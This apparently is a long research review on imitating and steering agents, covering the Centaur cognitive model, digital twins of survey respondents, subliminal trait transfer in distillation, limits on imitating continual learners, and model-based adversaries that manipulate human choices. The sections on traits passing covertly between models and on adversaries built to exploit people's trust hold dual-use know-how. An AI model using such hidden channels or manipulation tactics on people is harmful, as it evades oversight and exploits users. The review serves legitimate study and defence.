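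Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur by removing information from its input on the four tasks where it predicts people best. One condition removed the instructions, another replaced them with an order to always output the letter J, and a third removed everything except the letters the person had pressed. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks in the first two conditions, and on two of the four in the third. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand the instructions.

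The first two conditions are weak evidence for this. A model that predicts what a person did should ignore an order that the person plainly didn't follow. Without the instructions, the record still describes each choice and the points it earned, so a good predictor could work out much of the task. The third condition is more convincing because it shows that patterns in the answers are enough to beat some specialised models. But Centaur did significantly better with its full input than in any of the altered conditions, so it must also use the rest of the input.

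*Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) raises a more philosophical objection. It argues that Centaur does the same task in all 160 experiments, which is to continue a story about a participant, and that only the stories differ. On this view, Centaur may be very good at continuing the stories, but it isn't doing what the participants do. Yudkowsky similarly denies that a predictor of text does what the writers did.

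### Letting Centaur make the choices

In these tests, Centaur was always given the person's real choices up to that point. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) also tested it playing on its own, with a history made up of its own choices.

In the first task, one slot machine paid out 80% of the time and another 20%, and after 50 rounds the two rates swapped. The agent to imitate was a simple artificial learner that kept an estimate of each machine's value and moved it partway toward each new result. Centaur predicted this learner's choices better than Llama did. But when the models played on their own, Llama's switch to the better machine looked more like the learner's. Centaur switched only weakly, and in some runs it stayed with the first machine to the end.

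Namazova and colleagues compare this with a rule that usually repeats the last choice. Like the driving rule that never brakes, this rule predicts most rounds correctly but tends to stay with one machine when it makes the choices itself.

The second task tests whether people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, and they do. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as the specialised model, but didn't show the effect when it played the task itself. Binz and colleagues had simulated Centaur on the same task and reported a human level of exploration. They summarised each run by the reward it earned and the weight it gave to gaining information, while Namazova and colleagues tracked how often Centaur chose the better machine as the rounds ran out. Both results could be right, but a model can evidently match people on summary measures without matching how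 their choices change from round to round.

The third task, sorting cards by a hidden rule that changes, wasn't in Psych-101. The specialised model was better at both predicting and playing, and Centaur made many more errors than people. Three tasks is a small sample, and the first compares Centaur with an artificial learner instead of people. Still, they show the problem the theory predicts for a mimic whose own past actions become part of its input.

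### Assistants as imitators

Most people use language models that developers have trained further to be helpful assistants. This further training seems to make the models worse at imitating people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduces Psych-201, a data set 3.5 times as large as Psych-101, and finds that such training consistently reduces the match with human behaviour across model families and sizes.

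One reason may be that people prefer answers they wouldn't write themselves. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) finds that training on human preferences doesn't by itself make a model's responses more human-like, and can make them less so. Training directly on people's responses worked much better. It made the model's responses harder to tell from human ones, and brought their length and variety closer to those of human responses in all four evaluations. Just telling the model to respond like a person had smaller or less consistent effects.

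### Populations and persons

Some users of these models, such as pollsters, care only about how a whole population answers. Others want to know what one person would say. A model can be good at the first and poor at the second. Suppose 60 of 100 people answer yes to a question and 40 answer no, and three models answer on behalf of each person:

| Model | Total yes answers | Distance from true distribution | People matched |
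|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes with probability 0.6 | 60 (on average) | 0 (on average) | 52% |
| Always says yes | 100 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Knows something about each person | 60 | 0 | 80% |

The first model matches the population average exactly but contains no information about individuals. The second matches more individuals but gets the population average badly wrong. The third wrongly answers no for ten people and yes for ten others, so its mistakes cancel out in the total.

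*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a model of the first kind, which its developers trained without interviews or individual records. On new questions from familiar surveys, its predicted distributions of answers had an average total variation distance of 0.045 from the true ones, compared with 0.056 when using the national figure. On a separate set of new questions, Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic that had seen a few examples, came closer than the specially trained model (0.033 against 0.047). These errors are small, but they are not evidence that either model could predict what a particular person thinks.

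### A person's agreement with themselves

People don't always give the same answer twice, so a model of one person is unlikely to match every answer. Researchers therefore ask the person the same questions again, often two weeks later, and treat the share of answers that stay the same as a ceiling on the model's accuracy. Many studies report a *normalized accuracy*, which *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes as the model's accuracy divided by the person's consistency.

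How often a person's answers agree with each other is a ceiling only for a model that samples its answers. If a person answers yes to a question 90% of the time, at random, any two of their answers agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and a perfect model that samples also matches them 82% of the time. A model that always outputs yes matches them 90% of the time because it leaves out the person's variation. Sampling at a low temperature similarly removes a chess player's occasional mistakes from a model's imitation of them.

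### Simulating 1,052 interviewees

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test based on interviews, reported in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They recruited 1,052 American adults, who each talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys, played five economic games for money and took part in five experiments. They repeated the surveys, games and experiments two weeks later.

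In a 2026 version of the study, Park and colleagues gave this material to Claude Opus 5.5 and told it to answer as the person would. They withheld the person's answers to the questions they were testing, and removed questions that overlapped too much with the interview. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the results were:

| Source of the answer | Matches with the person's answer |
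|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model with age, sex, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Model with both | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The model with both sources has a normalized accuracy of 92%, but giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% on the same scale, so improvement over that baseline is more informative. The model with both sources closes about two-thirds of the gap between the baseline and the person's own consistency, and the model with only demographic facts closes about 5%.

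Decision trees, a conventional statistical method, did almost as well, reaching 72.6%. They used demographics and other survey answers, and learned from other people's answers to the same questions. The language model didn't need other people's answers to the question, which is an advantage when a question is new. An open-weight language model that Park and colleagues trained on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers reached 75.2%.

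The interviews help partly because they contain the answers to about one question in ten. They also give some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Much of each interview is redundant for predicting answers. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

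The interviews and surveys didn't help with the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model given both missed the person's choice by 0.29 on average, slightly worse than the 0.28 from predicting the group's average. The participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The simulated players acted too much like people rationally trying to earn money, and more information about a person didn't correct this.

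Matching individuals better didn't fully correct the model's errors about the population either. The simulated answers had 70% of the real spread when the model was given only demographic facts, and 87% when it was given both sources. The model also exaggerated the effects of the five experiments, by a median factor of 8.2 with demographic facts and 4.9 with both sources, so someone who used it to plan an experiment would recruit too few people.

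### Digital twins

A *digital twin*, in this field, is a model of one particular person that answers new questions for them. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) allowed public testing of twins by releasing the answers of about 2,000 Americans to more than 500 questions. The first tests looked good, with the twins reaching about 72% accuracy on held-back questions, or 88% when normalized, according to *Synthetic Personalities*.

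For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects including privacy, luxury goods and sharing news. The researchers registered the 164 outcomes in advance and compared each person's answers with their twin's. They measured accuracy by how close the two answers were on the response scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833.

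| Information the model had | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (language model) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Hundreds of answers about a person raised accuracy by only 0.014 over a model given no information about them, and the gain over demographic facts was not statistically significant. Correlation is a better measure of whether the twins capture differences between people, because a model that gives everyone the same answer gets no credit for it. The correlation rose with more information, but only to 0.20, which is weak. The twins' averages weren't especially accurate either. Peng and colleagues calculate that they were about as far off as the average of ten randomly chosen people would be.

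They also point out that Park and colleagues had calculated their much higher correlation across all of one person's answers instead of across people on one question. If nearly everybody likes holidays and dislikes taxes, a model that predicts those answers for everyone will correlate well with each person's answers without being able to tell any two people apart.

The 2026 version of Park and colleagues' study tests this more directly. The model given only demographic facts agreed with the person 61% of the time, and with a model given no information about the person 75% of the time. With the interview and surveys, it agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the uninformed model 64% of the time. So these simulations captured something individual, at least on social attitudes.

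The two studies' results probably differ partly because of the questions. A long interview about someone's life, religion and politics is very useful for predicting their answers to a social survey, but personality tests may be little help in predicting whether they would share a particular article. The language model also matters. Park and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an older model, closed less of the gap on some of their measures.

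#### Predicting choices from other choices

People's descriptions of themselves seem to be poor predictors of what they do in experiments. Besides the evidence from the economic games, Synthetic Personalities reports that giving an ordinary chat model a description of the participant didn't improve its predictions of individual behaviour on Psych-201. A person's choices in one experiment may better predict their choices in another, but researchers can't test this with Psych-101 because it doesn't link the same person across experiments.

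Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, collected the missing data. Their data set has 261,551 choices by 591 people, each of whom did up to six of twelve tasks. The model reads a person's choices in one task and predicts their choices in another. When the two tasks were of different types, it had a lower log loss than Centaur in every category:

| Type of task predicted | Centaur | Cross-Centaur |
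|---|---|---|
| Learning which option pays best | 0.828 | 0.787 |
| Weighing risk, size and delay of rewards | 0.802 | 0.720 |
| Learning categories and quantities | 0.875 | 0.809 |
| Sharing and cooperating | 1.204 | 1.160 |

The gains amount to giving the person's actual choice 4% to 9% more probability. Some of this must come from training on these tasks, which Centaur lacked. But Asano and colleagues found that the gains also depended on reading the right person's choices, so people carry measurable habits from one kind of task to another. These habits predict a person's choices much less well than a person's opinions predict their other opinions.

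### Models that learn from other models

AI models should be easier to imitate than people, because an observer can reset them, ask them millions of questions and, in some cases, see the probability of every possible answer. Training one model, the *student*, on the outputs of another, the *teacher*, is called *distillation*. Developers use it to transfer abilities from a large model to a smaller one.

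A student can also pick up traits that nobody meant to pass on. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers tell the teacher, for example, that it is obsessed with cats, and then have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They train the student on the numbers alone. When asked afterward for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

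Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google.

A toy calculation shows how this could happen, and why it would matter whether the student and teacher started as the same model. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. It answers a question about numbers with a + b, and its enthusiasm for cats equals a. The teacher is a copy with a changed to 1, so its answer and its enthusiasm are both 1. The student starts with both weights at 0 and is trained only to give the teacher's answer about numbers. Ordinary training changes both weights equally, so it stops at a = b = 0.5. The student then gives the same answer about numbers as the teacher and has half the teacher's enthusiasm for cats.

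If a different student's enthusiasm were a − b, the same training would leave it at 0. Training on the numbers transfers the trait only to a student whose weights have the same functions as the teacher's.

In general, suppose the teacher's weights differ by a small change Δ from the starting point it shares with the student, and let g be the gradient of a model's output on some question with respect to its weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g · Δ. One small step of training on the squared difference moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of (g · Δ)g. The part of this movement along Δ is proportional to (g · Δ)², which is never negative. So a small step of training on the teacher's answer to any question either moves the student's weights toward the teacher's or leaves them where they are. This is not guaranteed if the two models have different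 starting points.

The calculation treats the teacher as a slightly altered copy. A teacher with an added instruction has the same weights as before, so the explanation applies to it only by analogy. The explanation also doesn't predict how large the effect will be. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, the technique that Binz and colleagues used for Centaur. The effect would then come from one training method rather than being a general risk of distillation. The paper focuses on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how customers' versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are trained, so its explanation may not cover the models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably.

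Until this is settled, anyone who trains a model on another model's outputs can't rely on deleting every mention of an unwanted trait to keep it out. Different learners can learn different things from the same record, and a person who read the numbers would learn nothing about cats.

### Imitating an agent that keeps learning

Park and colleagues' simulations represent people as they were on the day of the interview, but real people keep learning. Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (March 2026) that practical imitators can't copy this ability to keep learning, however much of the agent's learning they are trained on.

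In an example from Byrnes, a neural network learns the video game Breakout by trial and error over a million steps. A *transformer*, the kind of network behind most language models, trains on the record of its moves, including the bad early ones. The designers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it continue playing. Over the next ten million moves, the original learner might find strategies it had never used before, but Byrnes expects that the transformer won't.

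His reason is that the transformer's hypothesis class contains only what a transformer with fixed weights can compute. The learner improved by changing its weights repeatedly, with each change building on the ones before. The transformer would have to reproduce all of this in its activations while it reads the history, so the problem isn't realizable in the sense of the earlier theorems. An ideal imitator that considered every program would eventually find the learner's own algorithm, and would then keep improving as the learner does.

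Since a policy can include learning, nothing rules out imitating a learner in principle. The difficulty depends largely on how much the learner has to remember. A commenter on Byrnes's post trained a small network to imitate a standard rule for choosing among slot machines, using runs of 50 rounds, and the network kept learning successfully until round 100. But that rule only needs to track how often it has tried each machine and how well each has paid, which is ten numbers for five machines, while the Breakout player has to track all its weights.

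In the task with the swapped slot machines, Llama, with its weights fixed, changed machines much as the artificial learner did. This is similar evidence that Centaur's failure on the same task can't be due to transformers being generally unable to imitate learning over a hundred rounds.

#### Learning by taking notes

Some commenters think a language model could get around the limit by writing out its reasoning. A transformer uses a fixed number of layers to produce each word, which limits how many steps of reasoning can build on one another. If the model writes down what it has worked out, it can start the next step from there. Training with rewards could teach it to write explanations that it can easily use later.

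Byrnes replies with a thought experiment in which developers remove all linear algebra from a model's training data and then give it the textbooks to read. He predicts that the model could never build on the subject, whereas a person with the same books would understand them after weeks or months. He argues that nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices, and the model's weights never change, so it would read every page, including its own notes, as a beginner.

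Nobody has run this experiment. One commenter responds that a model might learn to write notes that suit it better than any textbook, and that much useful work needs few new concepts. Another points out that ten years ago the same argument would have seemed to rule out models doing programming tasks that take an expert eight hours. Byrnes doesn't count those tasks as learning, because he says a model that has read billions of lines of code can do them by combining what it already knows.

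#### Whether anyone has shown it

The direct evidence comes from research that trains transformers on the histories of other learning systems. A commenter cited *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* as a counterexample because its imitator, trained on another system's learning history, could reportedly learn new but fairly basic control tasks very different from the one it had trained on. When Byrnes asked for evidence that the imitator could outdo its training data, the commenter pointed to a graph in which it improves faster than the learner it had copied. Byrnes objected that the imitator had probably trained on later and better play than the graph shows. Similarly, someone who watches a friend spend an hour working out how to win a game can then win quickly without having learned how to work such things out. The commenter conceded the point about the graph but still thought,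 with less confidence, that the results on new tasks showed more than this kind of copying.

The same commenter gave OmniRL, a system trained on many artificial tasks, as a second example. It adapts to tasks unlike those it trained on, which suggests it has learned something about how to learn. But it doesn't outperform good systems that learn the task directly.

Byrnes proposes a test that would separate the two explanations. The experimenter ends the record while the learner is still improving, then checks whether the imitator goes on to play better than anything in the record. He knows of no study that has reported such improvement. Few people may have tried the test, so this doesn't prove that transformers can't imitate long-term learning, but the current evidence that they can comes from small problems.

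Another reply is that the obstacle is the transformer, not imitation. A network with a very large memory that it updates at every step could store another system's weights there and change them as that system would. Byrnes agrees that such a network is possible in theory but doubts that training would ever produce it. Designers could also let the imitator change its own weights as it works, but he thinks it would then improve because of the learning rule they gave it and no longer because of imitation.

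This matters to anyone who chose imitation for safety, because Cohen and Hutter's argument relies on the imitator behaving as people do. If the imitator learned by some other rule for a year, its behaviour would depend on that rule as well as on the people in the record. An imitator that doesn't learn falls further behind the person it copies and needs new records to keep up.

Byrnes's objection does not apply to Christiano's definition of a person through a log, because the definition covers every program, including those that learn as the person does. But any practical version would have to stand in for someone who reflects for centuries. In the evidence here, the longest learning process that a transformer has imitated is a hundred rounds with two slot machines.

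## Steering an agent whose responses follow a fixed rule

A model that couldn't replace an agent for long may still be good enough to influence it. A steerer leaves the agent in place and uses the model for rehearsal, in a repeating cycle:

- Record how the agent responds to various inputs, and fit a model to the record.
- Search the model for a *plan*, a rule for choosing inputs, that makes the model behave as desired.
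- Follow the plan with the real agent.
- Compare the agent's replies with the model's predictions, correct the model and search again.

A plan can be a fixed series of inputs, or it can react to the agent's outputs. The method assumes that the agent's policy is the same when the steerer uses the model as when the steerer collected the data. That policy may include learning from the inputs.

### The best reply to an automaton

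*Learning Models of Intelligent Agents* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1996) applies this method to repeated two-player games. The agent treats its opponent as a finite automaton, which it infers from the opponent's inputs and outputs with no teacher to check its guesses. It then computes a *best response*, the strategy that earns the most against that automaton.

Computing a best response is feasible because an automaton's current state determines how it will respond to anything that comes next. The steerer therefore needs one decision for each state instead of one for each history. Tit for tat has two states. Let V_C be the most that the steerer can earn from now on when the player is about to cooperate, and V_D the most it can earn when the player is about to defect. Each round of delay multiplies the value of points by a *discount factor* γ. (The same mathematics describes a match that continues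 after each round with probability γ.) Then

V_C = max(3 + γV_C, 5 + γV_D)

V_D = max(0 + γV_C, 1 + γV_D).

The first option in each line is to cooperate and the second is to defect. Only three patterns of play can result:

| Steerer's play | Total | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 / (1 − γ) | 30 | 6 | 3.75 |
| Alternate, starting with a defection | 5 / (1 − γ²) | 26.3 | 6.67 | 5.21 |
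| Always defect | 5 + γ / (1 − γ) | 14 | 6 | 5.25 |

Cooperating is best when γ is above 2/3, alternating is best between 1/4 and 2/3, and defecting is best below 1/4. At γ = 0.9, V_C is 30 and V_D is 27, so defecting once and cooperating from then on earns 5 + 0.9 × 27, or 29.3, which is 0.7 points less than always cooperating. A steerer that cares only about the player's cooperation, and not about points, should cooperate whatever γ is.

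Carmel and Markovitch presented their first experiments only as a sign of the method's potential. In *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (1997), they tested it on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agent that modelled its opponents did better than agents that didn't adapt and agents that used reinforcement learning, which adjust their play based on rewards without modelling the opponent.

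### When the model fits but the plan fails

An unconditional cooperator and a tit-for-tat player fit a log of mutual cooperation equally well. A steerer that assumes the player always cooperates will plan to defect in every round and, at γ = 0.9, will expect to earn 50 points. If the player is using tit for tat, this plan earns 14, even though the steerer's model correctly predicted every move in the log.

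The steerer can recover most of the loss by correcting its model. The player's defection in round 2 contradicts the model, and if the steerer then switches to the correct model and cooperates from round 3, it earns 27.8 points in total. Against grim trigger, the steerer can't earn more than 14 points in total once it has defected, even if it corrects its model.

The opposite mistake may never be corrected. A steerer that takes an unconditional cooperator for tit for tat will cooperate in every round and earn 30 points, when it could have earned 50 by defecting. All its predictions are correct, so it has no reason to change its model. Comparing predictions with replies reveals only the errors that affect replies to the moves the steerer actually makes.

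The remedy is to explore, which Carmel and Markovitch found could improve their agent's results significantly. In a later paper, Carmel and Markovitch (1998) had the agent keep a probability for each of several models of its opponent. The agent values each move both for the points it should bring in the long run and for what it would reveal about the opponent. With γ = 0.9, a steerer could run the three-round test described earlier (defect, cooperate, cooperate), stop as soon as it knows which player it faces, and then play the best response:

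| Player | Never test, always cooperate | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 30 | 48.2 |
| Tit for tat | 30 | 29.3 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | 12.3 |

If the three players are equally likely, testing earns 29.9 points on average, almost the same as never testing. If the chance of grim trigger is only one in five and the other two are equally likely, testing earns an average of 33.5. Carmel and Markovitch's algorithm finds a nearly optimal way to explore for a given set of models and probabilities, and it did better than other exploration methods in the prisoner's dilemma.

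### When a plan carries over to the agent

The model must correctly predict the agent's responses to the histories that the plan will produce, but it can be wrong about other histories. The best inputs for steering are often ones that nobody has tried, and a log of ordinary behaviour contains little evidence about how the agent would respond to them.

The record must also show what the inputs cause, not just what accompanies them. A shop's log may show that customers who received a discount code bought twice as often as others. If the shop sent its codes mainly to people who had already filled a basket, sending them to everyone would have much less effect than the log suggests. Choosing inputs at random while collecting the data avoids this problem.

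Even with a perfect model, a steerer can't get behaviour that the agent is incapable of. Tit for tat copies its partner's last move, so a steerer can get any series of moves from it after the first round. Once grim trigger switches from cooperation to defection, no inputs will make it switch back. An unconditional cooperator will never defect. Because the unsteady tit-for-tat player acts partly by chance, even steady cooperation gets it to cooperate in only 80% of rounds in the long run. A steerer with a correct automaton can search it to find which behaviours are possible. If the automaton has n states, every reachable state is at most n − 1 inputs away.

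The steerer also needs control over enough of what the agent responds to. Suppose a player has ten partners and each round copies the last move of one of them, picked at random. A single partner determines only a tenth of the player's moves, however well it understands the rule. Similarly, a customer's letters are only part of what a clerk responds to if the clerk also receives instructions from a manager.

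Finally, the policy must not change between the recording and the plan. It may change for reasons unrelated to the steerer, such as a new rulebook for the clerk, or because the agent notices what the steerer is doing.

### How a search finds the model's mistakes

Searching for the best plan tends to select plans that the model overrates. If 1,000 plans each work half the time, and the model's estimates of their success rates have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the best-looking plan will have an estimated success rate of about 66% on average, but it will still work only half the time. A more thorough search increases the overestimate. With a million such plans, the highest estimate would be about 74%.

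Mistakes too rare to matter for prediction can therefore ruin a plan. Random checks will almost certainly miss an error that affects one opening in a million, but a search will always choose that opening if the error makes it look best.

In practice, the model's errors are usually largest for histories unlike those in the data, and nothing stops a search for a plan from reaching such histories. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) call this problem *extrapolation error* in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. Their remedy is to try the plan on real people, add the results to the data, retrain the model and repeat. Each failed plan then supplies data about situations where the model overestimated the plan's success, much as DAgger's corrections do for an imitator. Dezfouli and colleagues conjecture that the procedure will often converge, but they don't prove it. It also doesn't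 correct the model's underestimates of good plans, unless the steerer explores by trying plans that the model rates poorly.

### Biasing a choice between two options

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) describes a psychology task for testing this kind of influence on people. A person chooses between two options 100 times and sometimes gets a small reward. The steerer wants the person to pick one option, the target, as often as possible. It decides in which rounds each option would give a reward, but each option must have exactly 25 such rounds. The person learns only whether the option they picked gave a reward.

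There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to place the rewards. Someone without a model of the agent might put the target option's rewards at the beginning and the other option's at the end, expecting early rewards to have a lasting effect. With a model, they can search for a better schedule.

Dan and Loewenstein first tried this in simulation. The "person" was a *Q-learner*, a program that estimates the value of each option from experience and more often picks the one with the higher estimate. They compared schedules fixed in advance with ones that react to each choice, and schedules based on the right model with ones based on a different model of human choice, called CATIE. The percentages show how often the Q-learner picked the target:

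| Basis of the schedule | Fixed in advance | Reacts to choices |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model | 64% | 70% |
| First impressions | 55% | – |
| Wrong model | 53% | 52% |

An accurate model was much better than the rule of thumb, but a wrong model was slightly worse than having none. Reacting to the learner's choices helped only when the model was right.

### Steering people in three tasks

Dezfouli and colleagues applied the method to people. For each of three tasks, they trained a small neural network to predict people's choices from earlier choices, rewards and whatever appeared on the screen. They then froze this network and used reinforcement learning to train a second one, the *adversary*, to steer it. Finally, they used the adversary to steer new participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs.

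The first task, from Dan and Loewenstein, was a choice between two options. The model learned from 484 people who had faced ordinary reward schedules. The adversary then led 157 new participants to choose the target option 70% of the time. Both options carried the same number of rewards, so one might have expected 50%.

Simulations show that the adversary began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the simulated person had settled on the target, the adversary placed the other option's rewards in rounds where the person was unlikely to pick it, so the person never saw most of them. It also saved some of the target's rewards to win the person back after a switch. If the person tended to return to the target after trying the other option without reward, the adversary put a reward on the other option just after each such try.

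The second task tests self-control. Over 350 trials, people press a key when they see a common symbol and hold back when they see a rare one, which appears in 10% of trials. The adversary could choose when the rare symbol appeared, but not how often. It received no information about the current participant's responses, so it had to follow a plan made in advance. The model had learned from 770 people who saw the rare symbol at random times. The 139 people who faced the adversary made an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the timing was random. The adversary put more of the rare symbols toward the end, when people tended to make mistakes, but not so many that people would become alert again.

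In the third task, people invested money with the adversary, which played the trustee. In each of ten rounds, the investor received 20 units and could send any part of them to the trustee. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the trustee could return any part of the tripled sum. The model learned from 232 people who had played against a trustee that repaid at random. Dezfouli and colleagues then trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to equalize the two players' total earnings.

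The selfish adversary repaid generously at first, cut its repayments once the investor trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. Tested on 209 people, it earned significantly more than the random trustee or the fair adversary. The fair adversary, tested on 155 people, left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than the other two did. It also had to build trust early. If the investor sends 10 units, returning a third of the tripled amount leaves both players with 20 for the round. But an investor who sends fewer than 5 ends up ahead whatever the trustee does.

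#### How much the model contributed

All four adversaries moved people in the intended direction, but the comparisons don't show how much of the effect required a model. A trustee that picks its repayments at random returns, on average, half of what it receives, so another trustee could easily earn more. In the first task, a simple schedule based on first impressions might also have led people to choose the target more than 50% of the time.

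Swapping the adversaries gives better evidence. The adversary trained on the model of people got a simulated Q-learner to pick the target 55.2% of the time, compared with 73.4% for one trained on Q-learners. The Q-learner's adversary reached 58.1% against the model of people, compared with 76.4% for the adversary trained on that model. So the adversaries relied on response patterns specific to the agent they had trained on. These were simulations, and Dezfouli and colleagues didn't report testing a swapped adversary on real people.

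The adversary did worse against people (70%) than against the model of people (76.4%). Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people they tested may have differed from those in the training data. Another possible cause is that the adversary had learned to exploit some of the model's errors. During training, the history consisted of the model's own choices, as it did when Centaur played on its own, so small errors can build up. During the experiment, the model received each person's real choices, which kept its estimate of that person up to date. The gap almost disappeared for Q-learners (73.4%, against 73.8% for the model), which fits both explanations, because the test learners were of the same kind as those in the training data and were simple to model.

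### The choice engineering competition

Dan and Loewenstein proposed a competition to test whether models of choice work better on people than psychological rules of thumb. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* reports the result. Teams of academics designed reward schedules for the two-option task, using either a quantitative model or qualitative principles. According to *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, the organisers tested the schedules on 3,521 people, each of whom faced only one schedule.

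*Towards Choice Engineering* (2025) states that the reward schedules built on quantitative models were the most effective. But *Behind RaCaS* says that RaCaS, an algorithm that relies on people's attraction to regular patterns, won the competition. RaCaS rewards the target option in an orderly sequence, with gradually longer gaps between rewards. When the person tries the other option, they get no reward at first, and the target's pattern stops. The competition had separate tracks for schedules fixed in advance and schedules that react to choices, so the two claims may refer to different tracks.

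A competition compares the best entries submitted, and a clever designer can make up for a weak approach. Still, RaCaS suggests that a steerer can succeed with one accurate idea about how people respond, without a detailed model of their choices.

### Using a model to detect influence

A model of people can also help protect them from steering. Micah Carroll and colleagues have used a model of users to detect unwanted influence by recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or posts a person sees. A recommender that earns rewards for clicks over many months could benefit from changing what people like, for instance by moving them toward interests that are easier to satisfy. Its designers might not notice, since clicks would go up whether it changed people's interests or got better at serving the ones they already had.

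A designer who has a model of how users' tastes change can test a proposed recommender in simulation before any real user sees it. The designer then has to compare the simulated changes with some standard, such as how the same users' tastes would have changed if they had seen a neutral selection of items. The choice of standard is partly an ethical question, because people's tastes always change and some changes are welcome.

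As with steering, the model must correctly predict how users will respond to the new recommender, although its data come from old ones. A search for effective influence would also exploit the model's mistakes, so it might raise false alarms or miss methods of influence that the model doesn't include. A false alarm would give the designer something extra to investigate, but a missed method is worse because the designer may release the recommender believing it to be safe.

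### Whether a steerer needs a model

A steerer can succeed without a model of the agent. "Always cooperate" is the best response to tit for tat at γ = 0.9, and a steerer might discover this by trial and error or cooperate simply because it is nice. An adversary could in principle also learn by practising on people directly, but Dezfouli and colleagues rejected this because people respond slowly and the training takes too many attempts. In the task with two options, they compared 18 training settings at nine stages each, with 2,000 simulated runs per comparison. Picking the best version therefore took 324,000 runs of 100 choices each, whereas the model needed data from only 484 people.

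Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's *good regulator theorem* (1970) is often taken to mean that anything capable of controlling a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues argue in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that the theorem proves much less. Under several strong assumptions, it shows that a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby then interpret that policy as a model, with the action for each state representing that state. But the policy may take the same action in every state, an objection that John Wentworth discussed in 2021. For example, a steerer that always cooperates has a deterministic policy, but its behaviour contains no information about how its partner would respond to a defection.

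Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result for agents that can achieve many different goals. Their agent receives a goal along with the history and chooses its actions accordingly. A goal may consist of several steps in order, such as getting a player to cooperate, then to defect, then to cooperate again, and it may offer alternatives. The agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent on every goal of up to n steps. The theorem says that its policy then determines the probability P of each possible result of each action, with an error of at most

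√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

One can extract the probabilities by giving the agent a series of choices between two incompatible goals and seeing which it pursues. For a steerer of the unsteady tit-for-tat player, one goal might be for the player to cooperate at most k times in 100 rounds after the steerer has cooperated, and the other for it to cooperate more than k times. The steerer has to commit to a goal with its first move. As k varies, a very good steerer will switch goals near k = 80, which reveals that the player cooperates about 80% of the time after the steerer cooperates.

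For P = 0.8, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the formula limits the error to 0.06. If the steerer succeeds half as often as the best possible one, the limit rises only to 0.08. Long goals are therefore informative even when the steerer is mediocre. In this example the probabilities are the player's policy, so anyone who can question a sufficiently versatile steerer could use its answers to build an imitator of the player.

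The result doesn't extend to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for immediate goals needn't contain any information about the probabilities. For example, cooperating is the best way to get the unsteady player to cooperate in the next round, whether it then does so 80% of the time or 60%. A steerer with a single fixed purpose may also reveal very little about these probabilities.

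The experiments used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the extracted probabilities were still accurate on average. The probabilities became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, but an agent steering people never does. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that see only part of their environment. The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a world model, but not that the agent uses one to plan. People would disagree about whether this counts as having a model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "world model"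 surprisingly ambiguous and notes that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing one.

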